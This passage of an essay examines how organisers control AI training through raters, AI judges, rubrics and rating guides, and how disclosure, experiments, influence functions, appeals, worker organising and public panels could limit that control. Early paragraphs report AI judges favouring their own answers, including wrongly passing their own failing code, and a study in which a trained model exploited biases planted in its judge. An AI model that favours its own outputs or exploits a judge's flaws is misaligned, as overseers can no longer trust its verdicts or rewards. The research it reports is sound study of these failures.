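AI judges also tend to favour their own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, and it appeared both with and without a rubric. Naming the author of each answer reduced it slightly.

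The comparison has different judges rate the same answer, so a model does not count as biased just for writing better answers. But the comparison cannot show which judge was right. A model may apply the same standard of good medicine when writing and judging, and that standard could be better than the other judges'.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by using tasks that a program can check. On tests that the code had failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a pass when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on the coding tests were correct. The bias varied widely between models, and some judges showed none. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias on an instruction-following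 test but did not remove it.

A laboratory that uses its own model as the judge may therefore reward its next model for writing like the last one. It could also bias the judge deliberately. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) put known biases into a judge and reliably got the model in training to exploit them. They did this to study reward hacking, but an organiser could use the same technique to steer a model without changing the published rubric.

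### Principles do not apply themselves

Even with better judges and rubrics, written principles would still leave raters some discretion. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to argue that even a perfectly clear principle leaves open which facts matter and how broadly to read it. When a model replaces the raters, the model makes these decisions, and Buyl and colleagues' measurements suggest it may rank principles quite differently from human raters.

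One advantage of using models as interpreters is that a company can require a reason for every verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, and the explanations helped them classify the model judges' mistakes. However, the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, and a company can keep the explanations to itself.

Disagreement among raters is also a useful sign that a principle is unclear. Reiter and colleagues found that a single judge model mostly repeats its own answers. Its interpretation can therefore easily be mistaken for the plain meaning of the text. Using several different judge models would restore some disagreement, but only among the models the company selects.

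### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI's latest public standard deliberately leaves a good deal to interpretation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI explained that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. It reorganised the document, on which it had consulted the public a year earlier, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

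According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

Faithfulness to intent allows a model to look beyond the literal wording of an instruction. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, but it should state this assumption and let the user correct it. A passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* applies the same approach to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Model Spec. The model is therefore supposed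 to interpret the standard that governs it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in hard cases.

OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae, the company argued that style should suit each user, and that the user's feedback and context show what they prefer. This gives individual users more control over tone, but it relies on user feedback, the kind of signal that went wrong in GPT-4o.

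The document sets a firmer rule on objectivity as a safeguard. A user can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems likely to prefer it. In one example that Mowshowitz reproduces, a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and should still get both sides. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

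### A rule people can read, a judge they cannot question

Publishing the standard lets outsiders dispute it. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and objected that OpenAI had removed its separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. He also noticed that users could now override a rule about controlling side effects. Outsiders can't check the guides for Project Lily this way unless someone leaks them.

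To turn a public standard into a reward, someone has to write the rubrics, set the weights, choose the judge, and give it instructions and examples. A company can publish its principles and keep all of this private.

Replacing people with AI judges also removes checks that a rubric cannot provide. A person rating without a checklist may notice a fault that nobody thought to list, such as the padding that the medical rubrics encouraged. Human raters can also talk to journalists, which an AI judge is unlikely to do. Much of what the public knows about the instructions at OpenAI and xAI comes from leaked documents and the people who worked with them.

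When a company replaces human raters with an AI judge, how much independent judgement it loses depends on how much the raters had. Contractors who must follow a detailed private guide and match gold-standard labels have little, so replacing them with an AI judge and the guide with a published rubric could leave outsiders better informed with little loss of judgement. The loss is greater where organisers let people decide for themselves, as Anthropic mostly did with its early crowdworkers. It is greatest on disputed questions of value, because an AI judge can settle thousands of them without anyone learning that people would have disagreed.

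## Which safeguards limit the organisers' control?

Rotating facilitators, or using an aggregation rule that resists exaggeration, limits how much facilitators and raters can influence the result, but it doesn't limit the organiser's power. An organiser can limit its own power by publishing how it collected the ratings, measuring how its choices affected the model, letting raters challenge its decisions, or handing some decisions to other people. These steps are listed roughly in order of how much power the organiser gives up, from least to most.

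### Disclosure

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, offer a questionnaire for anyone who builds a dataset from crowdworkers' judgements. Its questions follow the project through five stages:

- the task: the exact instructions, how the organisers chose the wording, and what risks the raters faced
- the raters: which perspectives the organisers favoured or screened out, and whether people affected by the model took part
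- the platform: what the work paid, and how raters could contact the organisers
- the analysis: how the organisers defined quality, where raters disagreed, and how individual answers became final labels
- the release: whether raters knew what would happen to the data, and whether they could later withdraw theirs

The form's question about screening would expose a company that selects raters by opinion while publishing balanced figures for age and gender. In an invented example from Díaz and colleagues, the organisers pick several tweets they all consider plainly toxic and drop any applicant who disagrees. A reader who knows this can judge whether the test measured applicants' care or their opinions. Filling in the form takes little more than staff time. The form restrains only hidden control, because organisers can still steer their raters as much as they like and report it truthfully.

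Large companies disclose much less than the form calls for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 pieces of information about their leading models of mid-2025. Twelve of these concern how the company acquired its data, and three of the twelve cover the people paid to produce it: where the company got the human data, what instructions it gave, and how it treated the workers. For the last of these, a company has to state the workers' pay, their protections, and any country with at least a quarter of the workers.

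| Company | Points for data acquisition, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 |
| Writer | 7 |
| Google, Meta | 4 each |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 each |

OpenAI therefore disclosed at most one of the three items about human data. xAI scored zero on all three in the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*.

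A company can get a high transparency score without telling outsiders much about its raters. It can earn the point for labour practices by stating that it doesn't know what they are, and it can earn other points by having nothing to report. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, for example, IBM receives the point for notifying users about training on their data because it said it does no such training.

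The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half the items, made others stricter and assessed a different set of companies. But they also found that companies had stopped publishing things they had published before.

Lambert notes that even among open models, whose weights anyone can download, none comes with both its human preference data and a full account of how the data was collected. NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are the largest recent public sets of human preferences released for models. Lambert adds that a data supplier's default contract often forbids the buyer to release the data, so a laboratory that wants to release it has to negotiate for the right.

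Companies defend this silence as protection of trade secrets, which is reasonable for some of the material. A detailed guide with hundreds of worked examples may reflect years of learning about what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. But a rival learns little about training from a rater's hourly pay, the rule for dropping raters or the share of ratings discarded. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and the wish for a competitive edge discourage openness about data and computing. They also note that some companies disclose almost everything while others in the same market disclose nothing, which suggests that secrecy is more a choice than a necessity. However, the most open companies mainly sell to businesses, so their example may not show how much openness would harm the maker of a popular chatbot.

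Publishing a guide also makes it easier to game. Applicants could rehearse the expected answers, and a contractor who wanted to cheat could paste the guide into a chatbot. Most of this risk comes from the test items, which an organiser can keep secret while they are in use and publish afterwards. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, so companies can publish such guides at least after the work is over. A company could also let an outside auditor read any material that has to stay confidential and report whether the public description is accurate.

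### Testing the effect of an instruction

A published guide tells outsiders what raters read but not how much it changed their choices. An organiser could measure that with a randomised experiment. Suppose a company wants to know what happens if it adds "Do not reassure users without good grounds" to its guide:

1. It collects 5,000 pairs of replies for rating and sets aside another 2,000 for the final test.
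2. It assigns raters at random to the guide with the new sentence or the guide without it.
3. It splits each group at random into two teams, and all four teams rate the same 5,000 pairs.
4. It trains one reward model on each team's ratings, using the same starting model and settings.
5. It counts how often two reward models choose different winners among the 2,000 held-out pairs.

Splitting the groups provides a baseline, because reward models trained on different people's judgements disagree even when everyone has read the same instructions. If two models from the same guide disagree on 12% of the held-out pairs, and two models from different guides disagree on 17%, the sentence that differs between the guides accounts for roughly 5 percentage points of disagreement. Reading the 340 or so pairs on which the models from different guides disagree would show how the sentence changed their preferences,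 for instance towards blunter replies to the user panicking about a presentation.

The company should repeat the training with different random seeds to check that the 5 points are not due to chance in one run. It should also spread several supervisors across both groups, so that one supervisor's advice isn't mistaken for an effect of the sentence. The count also misses changes in the size of a reward gap that leave the winner the same, and training can amplify those changes too.

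If four teams each rate 5,000 pairs, they make 20,000 comparisons, which would cost at least $20,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison. That is modest compared with the $500,000 he gives for a smaller data contract, and the company can still train on the ratings made under whichever guide it keeps.

Researchers have randomised the layout of labelling tasks and the wording of questions, as in the experiments with tweets and the driving game, but laboratories do not appear to have published such a test of their own rating guides. *CrowdWorkSheets* describes an invented project whose organisers try several wordings in small trials and keep the one that confuses people least. These trials would not reveal a clear wording that biases every rater in the same direction.

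A private test can increase an organiser's control by showing which sentence steers raters best. The test becomes a safeguard if the company commits beforehand to publishing the result, or if an outsider chooses which sentences to test.

### Tracing errors to particular ratings

An influence function works in the other direction, from a fault in the reward model back to the ratings that contributed to it. It estimates how the model's error on a trusted set of comparisons, the validation set, would change if one training label counted slightly more:

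influence of a label = −(gradient of validation error) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of that label's error)

A gradient lists how fast an error changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian matrix, describes the curvature of the total training error. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient of the label's error into an estimated shift in the parameters. A positive result means giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation set.

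Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a large model, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an approximation in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They also compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took about 11 hours on their test setup, and calculating the influence scores took another minute and a half. An earlier method needed almost 29 hours.

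The researchers tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data, after reversing some labels so that the longer reply won. The method scored a reversed label worse than an untouched one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels reversed in favour of flattery, the figure was 71%.

The researchers then applied the method to the original data, with no labels reversed, and had people re-examine the 100 comparisons it rated most harmful. These people judged 47 of the labels wrong, 38 right and 15 a tie. In a random sample of 100 comparisons, they judged 13 labels wrong. The method is therefore useful for deciding which ratings to check, but an organiser who deleted everything it flagged would throw out many sound judgements.

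"Harmful" here means harmful to performance on the validation set, which someone has to choose. Min and colleagues looked for length bias using a validation set in which the better replies were short. An organiser that built the set from answers it preferred would find that the "errors" came from raters who disagreed with it. In a second, simulated experiment, the researchers used influence scores to bring a non-expert's priorities closer to an expert's. This suits extension in Coyne's sense but would undermine raters who are supposed to have authority.

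Outsiders could use the same tool to check the organiser if they supplied the validation set. A disability organisation, for example, could write 50 comparisons that matter to its members and ask which batches of ratings, or which version of the guide, had made the reward model get those comparisons wrong. Min and colleagues found that about 50 validation examples were enough to detect the biases they had planted. Accuracy fell when the validation set came from a different dataset, so the organisation's examples would have to resemble the company's own. The company would also have to run the calculation or give an auditor access to its labels and reward model.

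### Auditing the raters' emotional state

Organisers also control working conditions, which may affect both raters and their ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional agreement and postpone practical advice. This central hypothesis is untested.

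They calculate that if 20% of ratings came from strained raters, and strain made those raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply, overall support for that reply would rise by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. On an evenly split question, support would rise from 50% to 53%. Under the assumptions used earlier, a fully optimised model would then give the comforting reply about 77% of the time. Hiring more raters would not help if they worked under the same conditions.

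The audit itself examines finished models, so an outsider can run it. The auditor puts 200 prompts to each model, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and cases on the border between emotional support and refusal, and collects at least five replies to every prompt. Software then measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings, and the balance between validating and redirecting:

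validation to redirection ratio = (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

A reply to the panicking user with three sympathetic sentences and no advice would score 4. A reply with one sympathetic sentence followed by three practical ones would score 0.5. The hypothesis predicts high scores on distressing prompts and ordinary scores on neutral ones.

Such a pattern would not prove that strained raters caused it, because a company may want a comforting chatbot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3, a small open model, but it will test only whether the measurements work. Testing the cause directly would require tracking individual raters to see whether their preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, and only the companies hold those records. Most of the evidence on strain also comes from content moderators,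 who remove violent or abusive posts, rather than from people who compare chatbot replies.

### A right to contest

Raters often see a problem before an auditor does, but they can lose pay or work if they object. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers reported having had work rejected or not being paid for it. Unclear instructions often lead to rejection, and some platforms let the client keep the data from rejected work. These findings date from before 2022, and conditions for highly paid specialists may differ. Some platforms also let a client block a worker who sends feedback.

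An appeals process can exist only on paper. Karen's interview *AISW #105* features Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, who lost an account because of an AI tool and found "only a facade of an appeal process". In a real appeal, the rater would see the disputed item and the reason for the decision, someone other than the first reviewer would decide the appeal, and the organiser would restore the pay if the rater won. This would limit the organiser's power to enforce its views by rejecting work and dismissing raters. It need not cost much. If reviewers rejected 5% of ratings and raters appealed half of those, a second reviewer would check one rating in 40.

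Telling workers why they are suspected of cheating can make cheats harder to catch, which is why reviewers on OpenAI projects don't disclose their reasons for suspecting AI use. An independent reviewer who sees the evidence in confidence would be a compromise.

Appeals protect raters who followed the guide, but they don't help a rater who thinks the guide is wrong, because the second reviewer applies the same guide. The form could record that disagreement by asking both which reply the guide favours and which the rater would choose. For the panicking user, a rater could answer that the guide favours the practice plan but that the sympathetic reply is better. The organiser could still train on the first answer, and could compare the two to see where the guide overrides raters most often. The extra question takes time, and raters will answer it frankly only if their reviewers can't see the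 answer. The raters behind the Community Alignment dataset explained many of their choices in their own words, so collecting comments at scale is feasible, though getting an organiser to act on them is harder.

Raters are more likely to limit the organisers' control if they object together. Outsiders built two tools for Mechanical Turk workers: Turkopticon, a browser add-on for reviewing clients, and Dynamo, a site for planning joint action. Díaz and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Dynamo that counted 22 ideas for action and two active campaigns.

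In Kenya, workers have formed their own organisations. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* documents the conditions at the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi that led to the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports on the Data Labelers Association's campaign against underpaid work. In June 2026 the association joined other Kenyan and African groups in lobbying the International Labour Conference in Geneva, where governments, employers and workers were discussing a standard for platform work. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) lists some of the coalition's 11 demands. The groups wanted safeguards against unjustified account deactivation and opaque automated management, recognition as employees, and a way to settle disputes in the country where people do the work. They objected that Kenyan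 workers had to take local grievances to places such as the Netherlands.

The newest effort, Data Workers United, joins workers across borders. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that its first online meeting drew more than 100 people in late November 2026. Data workers from countries including the United States, Kenya, Argentina, Brazil and Germany run it with two organisations, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Superrr. They plan to build a network over two years, support workers in labour disputes and hold a world congress in autumn 2027. One participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet, since confidentiality clauses often forbid data workers to discuss their jobs. A colleague from Venezuela suggested starting by talking to others and collecting information.

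These groups mostly campaign about pay, safety and job security, not the content of rating guides. Their success could still affect the ratings, because raters who are protected from losing their accounts without good reason take less risk when they say an instruction is wrong. In Germany, workers at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have formed works councils, which are elected bodies with legal rights inside a company. These rights give them a stronger position than an online network has, but freelancers on a platform can rarely form a works council.

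### Transferring decisions

Raters and the public gain the most power when an organiser gives up a decision altogether. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out six "Democracy Levels" that describe how far an organisation has given up control of its decisions. The table applies these levels to a rating guide's section on political questions.

| Level | Who decides | What it could mean for the guide |
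|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | Staff write the section |
| 1 | The company, with public advice | A panel makes recommendations and staff interpret them |
| 2 | The public, subject to a veto | The panel writes the section, and the company can amend or veto it only by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | The public, with binding effect | The company must use the panel's section if that is legally and technically possible |
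| 4 | As level 3, with automatic triggers | A new panel meets whenever the company wants to change the section |
| 5 | The public also sets the process | A public system of checks and balances decides which questions need panels and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1, because the public's votes informed Anthropic without binding it. To reach level 2, Anthropic would have had to set rules beforehand for merging, rewording, and accepting or rejecting the public's statements. If it had promised to adopt the outcome, the exercise would have been level 3. By these definitions, OpenAI's 2025 consultation was also level 1.

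Companies have gone further outside AI training. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4. The board was not designed to represent the public, however, so a high level shows only that the company has handed over decision-making power. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately, by whether the participants are representative and well informed, have time to deliberate, and produce something usable. They warn against making the decisions of a poor process binding.

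The scope of the transfer matters as much as its level. A binding section on politics would have little effect if the company still set the weight of the political ratings and chose the AI judge. A serious transfer would also cover those choices and let the panel commission a test of the finished model.

Few decisions justify the effort of a transfer. Ovadya and colleagues think a transfer is most justified when a decision affects people outside the company, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Decisions about political messages aimed at particular voters meet all three conditions, but decisions about a chatbot's tone mostly don't.

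Speed is probably a more serious obstacle than money. OpenAI's grants for trying out democratic methods were $100,000 per team, a fifth of the price of Lambert's smaller data contract. But suppliers deliver ratings weekly, and when GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI had to change the model's instructions within days. A panel can't work at that pace, but it could set standing rules and let staff make emergency changes that expire unless the panel confirms them. Ovadya and colleagues also suggest making a decision binding for a limited period, such as two years.

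Shareholders may object that executives should not give away control of a product. Ovadya and colleagues answer that public trust has commercial value, and that pursuing profit serves society only where a company bears the costs it imposes on others. This answer gives the public a stronger reason to want a transfer of control than it gives a company to offer one.

The company's legal responsibility is a harder problem to solve. If a model trained on a panel's rule harms someone, the injured person will sue the company, not the 300 members of the public on the panel. Level 3 exempts decisions that the company can't legally carry out, but a lawful rule can still be unwise. The company could keep the right to withhold a model it considers unsafe, which would protect users without letting the company substitute its own rule.

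Level 2 fits this responsibility better, because a company that could have vetoed a rule remains answerable for it. The company would have to publish the permitted grounds for a veto in advance and give its reasons each time, to keep the veto from overriding the whole process. If it still rejected most of what the panel wrote, anyone could count the vetoes and see that the panel had only been giving advice.
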